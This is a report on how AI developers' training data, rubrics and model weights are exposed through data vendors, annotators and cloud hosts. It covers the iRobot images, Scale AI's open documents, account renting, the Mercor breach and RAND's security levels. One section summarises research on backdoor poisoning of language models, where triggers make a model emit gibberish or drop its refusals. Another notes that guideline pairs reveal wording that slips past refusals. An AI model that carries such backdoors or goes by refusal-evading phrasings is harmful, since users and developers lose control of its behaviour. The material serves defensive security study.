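# Security and custody of AI training data and model weights held by contractors and annotators

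## What do outside contractors hold when an AI model is built?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do much of the work through other firms. They buy training examples and test questions from data vendors, which recruit and manage the people who produce them. They often run their models on cloud companies' computers, and they let customers and outside testers use those models, in some cases before the public can. An annotator is anyone who labels, writes, rates or reviews the data used to train or test a model. Some annotators started by drawing boxes around cars in photographs, and vendors now also advertise for cardiologists, lawyers and screenwriters.

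All these outsiders hold something that a developer, a user or a worker would rather keep private, from a page of instructions to a complete working copy of a model. The damage from a leak varies just as widely.

### The route of a training task

Mercor is one of the largest data vendors. It started in 2023 as a jobs platform and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking its founders for professionals. The company says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of AI models, and roughly two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor says a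 funding round in November 2026 valued it at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 annotators for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. The article follows one of them, Katya (a pseudonym), from the job advertisement onward. A recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, had advertised copywriting work on LinkedIn from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her on camera. Mercor then offered her a job on condition that she sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

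Katya joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote sample chatbot requests, an ideal reply to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the reply ideal. One task took several hours. Other annotators reviewed the results before they went to the developer, whose name Katya never learned because managers spoke only of "the client". Mercor cancelled the project within days, then offered her work grading conversations between a chatbot and what looked like real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Within a few weeks, one freelancer working at home had handled both a developer's standards for a good answer and what seem to have been strangers' private chats.

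The industry calls the checklist a rubric. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing one to designing the bar exam for human lawyers. Developers use rubrics in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and a program adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks. A vendor builds a working imitation of PowerPoint, hires consultants and designers to write the rubric, and sells the package as a training environment. Anyone who obtains that package learns what the developer wants its next model to do well, and can use it to train a competing model.

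Other supply chains involve more companies. Scale AI, in which Meta owns 49%, recruits through a platform called Outlier. More than 900,000 freelancers work there for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in October 2026. A separate company, Persona, checks the freelancers' identities. A wage case in California also involved Scale AI's subsidiary Smart Ecosystem and another company, HireArt. Both companies, Scale AI and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). The defendants deny breaking the law, and in mid-November the judge had yet to give final approval. A developer that signs with Scale AI may therefore have its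 material pass through companies with which it has no contract.

Surge AI, Turing and Invisible sell comparable work. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* lists Turing and Invisible alongside Scale AI, and bianet's *Humans in the machine* adds Micro1 and DataAnnotation. Handshake, once only a job site for graduates, now places students and graduates in AI training projects, and the British platform Prolific draws 30% of its participants from expert professions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*.

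### The route of a finished model

Training produces a large file, called the model weights, which has to be loaded onto powerful computers before anyone can use the finished model. Google owns such computers and also rents them out. Many other developers rent at least some of theirs from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or a smaller cloud company, and the host then has the file on its machines.

Most customers never receive the model. They send text to it over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Some organisations want the model on their own premises, for instance because they are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists on-premises use by customers as one of five settings in which a developer has to protect weights; the others are training, research, internal use and the public API. The study, from an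 American non-profit research organisation, has become a common reference on AI model security.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, often need more access than paying customers get. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported testing three OpenAI models without the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking. An evaluator can do this without a copy of the weights, but during the test it can use a version of the model that the developer would not offer the public.

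### Six kinds of material

Between them, the two routes put six kinds of material in outsiders' hands.

| What outsiders hold | Who is harmed by a leak | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| User data: chats, images and recordings from people who use an AI product | The users, and other people they mention | No. Firms can delete their own copies, but nobody can make strangers forget or delete theirs |
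| Labelling guidelines: instructions, rubrics and examples for annotators | The developer, whose rivals learn what it is aiming for | No, but the information loses value as the developer revises its aims |
| Finished datasets and test tasks | The developer that paid for them, the vendor that sells them, and anyone who relies on the test scores | Partly. The developer can buy new test tasks; it cannot take the old data back from a rival |
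| Access to unreleased models | The developer, and the public if the model lacks its usual safeguards | Mostly. The developer can close the account, but answers already given stay given |
| Model weights | The developer, and the public if the model has dangerous abilities | No. Every copy works as well as the original |
| Annotators' own records: identity documents, face videos, recorded interviews, screenshots | The annotators | Partly. A passport office can issue a new passport, but a face stays the same |

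If leaked test tasks end up in a model's training data, the model can score well because it was trained on the answers, and the score no longer measures ability. Replacing the tasks is expensive because each one takes a professional several hours.

Vendors also collect a lot of data about the annotators themselves, though it gets less attention than the rest. Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026). Its published terms also provide for a screenshot about once a minute on some projects, with a warning that private messages may be captured. The European privacy group noyb alleges, in five complaints to regulators, that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and that repeated face checks break EU law. Scale AI calls the allegations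 unfounded and inaccurate and maintains that workers know of its practices and consent to them, according to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*.

Mercor faces a similar dispute after a data breach. Plaintiffs in at least seven class actions allege that the breach exposed contractors' recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted. If they are right about the screenshots, the breach may also have exposed AI developers' material, since a screenshot taken while someone grades a chat would show the chat and probably the grading rubric. Monitoring software that protects a developer from its annotators thus creates a second copy of the developer's material on another company's systems. RAND includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive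 data in its list of ways to steal a model, and the screenshots create the same weakness.

### What model weights are, and how large

A chatbot runs on a neural network, which is a very long series of multiplications and additions. The program turns the words of a question into numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, which does the same. The final layer produces a score for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights start out random, and training changes each of them slightly, many times, until the model's predictions become good. No one writes the weights by hand or could reconstruct them from memory.

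The size of the file follows from two quantities: how many weights there are, and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. Eight bits make a byte, so

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 140 gigabytes (GB), which would take about 19 minutes to transfer over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. Rounding every weight to 4 bits usually lowers the model's quality somewhat, but it shrinks the file to 35 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory stick and would transfer in a little under 5 minutes. A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB, and would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes to transfer.

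RAND estimated that the leading models of 2024 were in the terabyte range and expected models to get larger. It thought this size helps defenders, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. Size helps less if the thief finds a version whose weights have been rounded to make the file smaller. Such versions are common because they are cheaper to run.

Model weights attract thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND thought it might be possible to infer this from the weights. The stolen copy would run without the developer's filters or its monitoring of users.

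A labelling guideline, by contrast, may run to only a few pages, and the part that matters to a competitor may fit in a single screenshot. An annotator who photographs the monitor with a phone sends nothing over the network for security software to catch. Many people can have access to the same guideline. One annotator Dzieza interviewed, who was tagging Instagram videos for Meta, found about 5,000 others in the project's Slack. Research know-how is also easy to leak, since a brief conversation can be enough to pass it on, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Limiting file transfers makes good sense for a terabyte of weights but does very little to protect a page of text.

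### Custody, access and knowledge

Custody means holding a copy on systems one controls. A cloud company that runs a model has custody of the weights, even if special hardware is meant to stop it from reading them. Access means permission to view or query something that stays on another party's systems, as when a business sends questions to a model through an API. Knowledge is what a person remembers after logging off. An annotator who has applied a rubric for a month has knowledge of it, even if the document is later deleted.

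A developer can revoke access to a model that runs on its own servers, because the server checks each request and refuses those from closed accounts. Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, where the developer cannot cut off access. A contract may oblige the holder to delete the file, and the developer may even watch the deletion, but the developer cannot prove that no second copy exists. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked "irreversibly".

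Knowledge is even harder to take back. Mercor's contractors can describe their work only in general terms, and Dzieza found them so afraid of revealing too much that they invented codenames for their projects' codenames. Such agreements can deter contractors from talking, but contractors still keep what they have learned. Vendors do too. ChinaTalk reports that American developers pay up to four or five times more for exclusive rights to a training environment, but that the vendor still avoids its earlier mistakes when it builds a similar one for another customer.

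People who are given only access to data or a model can also end up with a copy or an imitation of it without permission. For example, an annotator can photograph a document they are allowed to read. A customer who can query a model can collect millions of its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Distillation doesn't reproduce the original weights, but RAND includes it among 38 ways of attacking a model, along with attacks through suppliers that have access to a developer's information.

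How much protection a set of weights needs depends on who might try to steal it. After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs and more experienced hackers who attack at random (OC1). SL2 can probably stop professionals who make a moderate effort against whatever looks easy (OC2). SL3 is for criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees (OC3). SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups (OC4), and SL5 most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5). RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. For work with contractors, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most. A developer at SL2 already reviews its suppliers'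 security, but SL3 adds specific defences against insiders and requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer itself. The scale covers weights but not training data, partly because developers scrape much of that data from public sources or buy it from others, and so never had exclusive control of it.

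## How do individual annotators leak or corrupt training data?

Annotators can leak training data without hacking anything, because the vendor has already given them access to it. In the best-documented cases, nobody seems to have meant any harm. Freelancers posted pictures in chat groups to get help with a task, and vendors shared project documents through links that anyone could open. Other annotators let strangers work through their accounts, or paste their tasks into a public chatbot to finish sooner. Using a chatbot can corrupt the data as well as leak it, because the developer receives a program's output instead of the human judgement it paid for.

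### The Roomba images

In autumn 2020, gig workers in Venezuela posted photographs from inside strangers' homes to private groups on Facebook, Discord and other sites. One series showed a young woman on the toilet. Another picture showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor, his face clearly visible. The pictures came from test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum cleaner. Guo (2022), in *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, traced them from the homes to the groups, and iRobot confirmed that its robots had taken them.

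iRobot gave test robots to employees and outside testers who had agreed to let the robots film their homes. It found some of the outside testers through a product-testing site called Betabound. Testers got gift cards worth $30 to $120. Each robot carried a green sticker warning that it was recording, and iRobot left it to the household to remove anything sensitive, "including children". According to copies of the agreement that testers shared for MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), iRobot promised to vet its vendors for privacy and security, hold them to strict confidentiality, and sign a data processing agreement with them, which is the contract that binds a company handling personal data on another's behalf.

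The robots sent their images to iRobot's servers, as the testers had agreed. iRobot then passed more than two million images to Scale AI for labelling, according to HotHardware's *It Sucks When Your Robot Vac Records You On The Toilet*. Whether this transfer broke a promise is disputed. The testers had accepted that iRobot could use their images for machine learning, and the agreement allowed for outside vendors, but none of the documents the testers shared mentioned that other people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests involving annotation had their own specific terms, but it refused to give reporters the agreements, citing legal reasons. The company says it removed the information that linked each image to a person, though it left the faces visible.

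Scale AI passed the images on to freelancers in several countries, including Venezuela. The agreement included a warning that iRobot might process testers' data in another country, but only for testers outside the United States. Several American testers said they had no idea their pictures were going abroad, though iRobot had made them no promise about this.

The freelancers who posted the images broke their agreement with Scale AI, which forbids sharing training images on social media. iRobot said the posts also violated its written non-disclosure agreement with the annotation company. Some testers think iRobot broke its own promise of confidentiality to them. One of them, Greg, an engineer who had tested more than 50 products, called it a clear breach.

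Eileen Guo, who reported the story, explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the freelancers shared the images to get help identifying strange shapes in homes that looked very different from those in Venezuela. A ban on sharing works badly when people are stuck on a task and paid to finish it. The chief executive of Hive, a competitor of Scale AI, told reporters that distributed workers will ask each other for help even though company policy always forbids it, and that this is very hard to control.

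iRobot could have prevented some of the harm before any freelancer saw the images. The screenshot of the woman on the toilet carried a note telling annotators not to tag it, because it was there only for context. An annotator had put a black circle over her face, but nobody had hidden anyone's face in the other leaked images. If iRobot had blurred the faces or left out the bathroom pictures, the same breach of contract would have done much less damage.

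After MIT Technology Review asked about the images in autumn 2022, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. By then the images had been online for about two years. iRobot says it notified the people shown in them, but it didn't answer when the magazine asked whether it would notify its other testers. Those who contacted the magazine had heard nothing. iRobot also said it was taking measures to prevent another leak, but didn't describe them. Scale AI said publicly that its contractors had broken their agreement. Nobody knows how many images leaked. Reporters saw at least 15 because someone sent them screenshots, and their interviews with annotators suggested there were more.

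### Documents that anyone could open

A vendor can expose a whole project even if no annotator posts anything. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of them labelled confidential, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025).

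At least seven of the documents were instruction manuals for Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. They described its problems, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. The Meta material included standards for how expressive a chatbot should sound and labelled audio clips for training its speech. The xAI files described at least 10 projects, including Project Xylophone, a set of 700 prompts meant to improve the chatbot's conversation on a wide range of topics.

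Scale AI used codenames to hide its clients from freelancers, but workers identified the clients anyway, and some of the Google files still carried Google's branding. Open spreadsheets also listed thousands of freelancers' personal email addresses next to labels such as "high quality" or "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Other files recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale AI had banned by mistake.

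Open links suited the way Scale AI worked. It had about 240,000 freelancers at the time, and annotation projects can start and end within days. To share a document only with the right people, a manager has to enter each person's account, add newcomers and remove everyone who leaves. A link pasted into a group chat works for everyone immediately, but the manager can't revoke one person's access without also cutting off everyone else. Business Insider found that workers kept their access after leaving a project.

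A link can also reach people it wasn't meant for. Malwarebytes' *Be careful what you put in “anyone with the link” Google Docs* (2026) explains that Google's search engine can list an "anyone with the link" document if the link appears somewhere public. A company called Pageloot discovered that a contractor had stored login details in an open document after a developer typed the company's web address into Google and the search box suggested what looked like a password. The Japanese game company Ateam left a Google Drive open from March 2017 to November 2023, exposing data on 935,779 people. Ateam said it had seen no evidence that anyone took the data, but that is weak reassurance because people can use an open link without identifying themselves.

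Someone could also have tampered with the editable documents. Annotators use the manual to decide what counts as a good answer, so one altered sentence could have changed the work of everyone on the project. Ticong mentions no case of this. Scale AI said it was conducting a thorough investigation and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

A few weeks later, reporters found the same weakness at Surge AI, which recruits annotators through its subsidiary DataAnnotation. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page set of safety guidelines, also in a public Google Doc. Surge AI took it down after Inc. got in touch. Its spokesperson said the document was several years old and purely for internal research, but it was last updated in July 2024, a year before the article, and was written directly to annotators. According to the guidelines,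 most of the changes let chatbots do more than before.

Under the guidelines, annotators had to reject an answer to "how do I break into an office building?" but could accept a general, high-level answer to "how do people break into office buildings?". Anyone trying to get around a chatbot's refusals could learn from such pairs which wording is likely to work. Annotators also had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Inc. did not establish which developer's models, if any, were trained under these rules.

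Later that month Business Insider reported that Surge AI had left documents about its work for Anthropic open to anyone with the link. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, one spreadsheet listed websites annotators could use, including Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, and others they should avoid, including The New York Times and Reddit. Many of the permitted sites restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar told Business Insider they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train models on their content.

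Anthropic said that Surge AI had made the spreadsheet without its involvement, and that it hadn't known the document existed and couldn't confirm the contents. Surge AI declined to comment on that point. It said it restricted documents by project and access level "where possible", and it locked these after Business Insider asked about them. If Anthropic's account is right, checking its own files would not have prevented the leak, because vendors write their own documents about a client's project, and these can be as revealing as anything the client sends them.

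In all three cases, the vendor closed the documents or restricted sharing after journalists called. The reporters could not say who had read the documents before them.

### The person at the keyboard

Background checks, identity checks and confidentiality agreements depend on the person who completed them being the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation from a 2024–25 reporting fellowship, found a market for buying, selling and renting annotators' accounts. It focused on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, but traders also offered accounts at Prolific and other companies.

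The market exists because Outlier pays people in different countries very different rates for similar work. Someone in Kenya who works through a Spanish account can earn closer to a Spanish wage, even after giving the account's owner a share. The reporters invented a Spaniard called Bartolome and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who called himself Felix, offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name.

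Felix needed Bartolome's address, phone number and photo ID. He connected through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a home internet connection, so that he would appear to Outlier to be in a household in Spain. Platforms can often recognise an ordinary virtual private network (VPN) by its well-known IP addresses, but a proxy that uses a home IP address is harder to detect. Outlier sent a confirmation code to Bartolome's phone and then asked for his ID. The reporters stopped there, so they don't know whether the identity check would have caught the fraud. Felix told them he obtained ten such accounts a day, but they could not confirm this.

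Some sellers were swindlers. Bartolome paid a man called Rehan $70 for an account and another $30 for an add-on that was supposed to prevent detection. Rehan then asked for $50 more and never handed over the account. The number of advertisements is therefore a poor estimate of how many rented accounts are in use.

A second experiment produced better evidence. Posing as a Romanian called Tudor, the reporters advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account in exchange for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya talked to him. One showed him a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, and said its owner let him keep half the earnings. Another sent pictures from his work on an Italian account, including dates and project names, and so leaked information about a client's projects to a stranger in order to get a job.

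Outlier catches some of these accounts. A third man, who said he managed a team, complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had detected them. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany also said the company had started banning many more people. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks, and whether criminals might get access to sensitive material. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said every contributor had to pass identity verification and that it monitored behaviour on the platform and investigated suspicious accounts.

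Business Insider also found at least 100 Facebook groups trading in such accounts, according to the undated excerpt in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. About 40 of them were removed for breaking Facebook's rules. Internal records showed that Scale AI had fought the fraud and restricted users from some countries. Neither investigation measured what share of annotation work is done through someone else's account.

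Most people who rent an account probably just want the wages. In other kinds of gig work, relatives share accounts, and migrants without papers sometimes borrow one from a friend. But renting an account defeats much of what a developer pays a vendor to do. The person reading the confidential task may not have signed any agreement, and the vendor doesn't know whom to question or sue over a leak. If the task includes users' chats, this unknown person sees those too.

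Governments can use the method too. American prosecutors have convicted people who helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at US companies under other people's identities. Nothing AlgorithmWatch reported ties the traders it met to North Korea or any other state. But a vendor that can't tell when a worker in Nairobi is using an account rented from a Canadian would also have trouble detecting a spy who did the same.

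### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator who pastes a task into a public chatbot sends the text to the company that runs the chatbot, which may compete with the client. If the annotator then submits the chatbot's answer as their own, the client trains or tests its model on another model's output. Researchers have measured how often workers use chatbots, mainly out of concern for data quality rather than secrecy.

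The earliest measurement of language model use by online workers is more than three years old. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise a text. Using keystroke records and a program that distinguishes human from machine writing, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

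Later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated the rate of chatbot use at around 30% on a summarising task when workers had no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. However, when the researchers asked workers not to use chatbots, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. Chatbots produced good summaries, but these were too similar to each other, which is a problem for anyone paying for a range of human answers.

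Crowdworkers' use of language models appears to have persisted. In a 2025 study, 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them to answer open-ended questions, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). The true rate is probably higher, since some people won't admit to it.

Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of chatbot use in their data. This is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the percentages of workers above, and it may be too low because some researchers won't have noticed. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

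Most of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions, such as warnings and attention checks. They still had to rely on weak evidence to spot it. The most common clues were a style that sounded like AI and answers that arrived suspiciously fast, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Only five used automatic detectors, which are unreliable, particularly when someone has paraphrased the AI's text or mixed it with their own. Six of the 44 kept at least some of the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently.

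It is unclear how far these rates apply to commercial AI training, because none of the studies measured confidential projects at vendors such as Mercor or Scale AI. Veselovsky and his co-authors studied summarising, which is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and warned that their result might not apply to other tasks. A specialist who earns much more and works under monitoring software has more to lose by cheating. But chatbots can now do far more of a specialist's work than they could in 2023, so the temptation has also grown. The rates are a good reason for developers to check their own projects, but not a reliable estimate of how much cheating they will find.

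Even a low rate of chatbot use among annotators could compromise confidentiality. If 1,000 annotators share a rubric and 1% paste it into a chatbot, ten people have sent it outside the project. Disabling copy and paste would make this harder, but an annotator could still retype the text.

### Deliberate tampering

An annotator could also deliberately try to change what a model learns by slipping harmful examples into the training data, which is called data poisoning. One aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

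*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. For the study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with proportionally more data for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, each consisting of ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

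The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

That experiment concerned pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Paid annotators mostly contribute to fine-tuning, a later stage that uses far less data to teach the model how to behave. Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples,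 even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These results show that a small number of bad examples can be enough, but not that an annotator could get them into a real model. The researchers put the examples into the training data themselves, while an annotator would have to get each one past reviewers and whatever filters the vendor and the developer use. The number 250 doesn't apply to annotation either, because it comes from pretraining and a backdoor that only produced gibberish. If every task took four hours, as some expert tasks do, 250 of them would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Quicker tasks or a group of rented accounts would shorten that.

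Anthropic considers getting data into the training set a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of examples they need. It notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive all the later training a commercial model goes through. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

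Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. Their paper is about what poisoned data can do to a model and reports no case of sabotage by a paid annotator. The annotators in the cases above wanted help, money or a quicker way to finish, so the evidence for leaks and shortcuts is much stronger than the evidence for sabotage.

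## What happens when one data vendor serves several competing AI labs?

An annotator usually sees one project at a time, but the vendor's systems can hold material from all its clients. In late March 2026, an intruder got into some of the systems at Mercor, a vendor then working for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and downloaded data. The intruder used malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that Mercor used.

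A shared vendor can also give one client an advantage over another without a break-in. It may sell the same data to several clients, or sell a stake in itself to one, as Scale AI did to Meta in 2025.

### How the attackers reached Mercor

The attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Attackers stole login credentials from the Trivy project. The security company Snyk dates the theft to 1 March, while a timeline by the blogger Robert puts it in late February. Aqua changed its credentials on 1 March, but the attackers still had a way in. On 19 March they redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, a site where programmers store and build software, to malicious code. Any system that requested one of those versions then downloaded the attackers' code. Aqua removed it about three hours later, but acknowledged that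 the attackers had regained access by 22 March.

LiteLLM lets an application send requests to many companies' AI models through one piece of software. Its programmers ran Trivy as part of their automatic checks. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, blamed three weaknesses in its release system. The system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM in that environment, where the malicious scanner could read them.

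The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where programmers download Python software. The code searched each computer it ran on for cloud logins, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

Accounts of the timing differ. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions went online on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and stayed up for about 40 minutes. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives the date as 27 March, perhaps because LiteLLM's notice lists that as the date of its last update. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that PyPI blocked the files 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, and it records more than 119,000 downloads.

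PyPI's figure for the duration is more plausible. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would have produced only 68,000 installs, even if every one had fetched a malicious version. LiteLLM itself warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the program before 16:00 UTC that day.

Simple precautions would have kept the malicious versions out. A company can "pin" a program, which means setting its computers to keep using one particular version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were protected because it was pinned, but PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all installs took the newest version. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", which stops a computer from installing any version less than, say, three days old. That would have worked here because PyPI blocked the malicious versions long before they were three days old.

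Mercor was one of many victims. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), puts the total at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Mercor was the first to officially acknowledge that it had been breached, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats.

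### What the attackers took

Mercor confirmed the breach at the end of March and published its findings on 25 June. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, reports that the intruder was in some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were gone within hours, but the intruder apparently had up to a week to use the access those versions provided. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly.

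In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It said it had no evidence that anyone had used the experts' data for fraud, and it offered them 24 months of free credit monitoring. Mercor said the effect on clients was also "very limited" because many of them have the work done on their own platforms. It did not say how many experts were affected or name any affected clients.

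The attackers claimed to have taken far more, and the extortion group Lapsus$ offered about 4 TB of Mercor's data for auction. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* lists the contents as 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database with résumés and personal data, 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents, and data about Mercor's private network.

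TechCrunch reporters saw a sample. It included material from Mercor's Slack and ticketing system, and videos that seemed to show workers talking to Mercor's AI, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* and SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. A genuine sample would show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but not that it had all 4 TB. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since the LiteLLM attack has been linked to a different group, TeamPCP.

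Lisa Gill, one of the workers who sued Mercor, filed a class action in a federal court in California on 1 April, alleging that the breach exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Her figure doesn't necessarily contradict Mercor's, because 40,000 people would be 0.8% of five million, which a company might well call a very limited subset.

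### Did the labs' training methods leak?

Some early coverage suggested that the labs had lost more than the workers had. In April, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) raised the possibility that the attackers had taken the blueprints for some of the world's most powerful models. Fortune (2026) described reports of leaked client datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. Wired, which first reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, said it was unclear how much the material would help a competitor.

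Wired's caution seems justified. Video interviews and identity documents make up almost three-quarters of the data Lapsus$ advertised, and its list has no separate category for clients' datasets. Much of the source code was probably Mercor's own. Lapsus$ was trying to sell the data, so it had a strong incentive to advertise any training secrets it found.

Rubrics take up little space, so file size is a poor guide to their value. Some could be in the Slack material that appeared in the sample, or in the screenshots that plaintiffs say the breach exposed. Mercor has reason to play down the damage to its clients, but even its description of that damage as "very limited" implies there was some.

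A competitor could learn a lab's aims from such material, but much less about how the lab trained the model, because the lab does the training on its own computers after the vendor delivers the data. Codenames would also make it harder to tell which lab had ordered a project. "Blueprints" is therefore probably too strong a word, although outsiders reportedly used information from the breach to help find a restricted AI model.

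### How clients, workers and investors reacted

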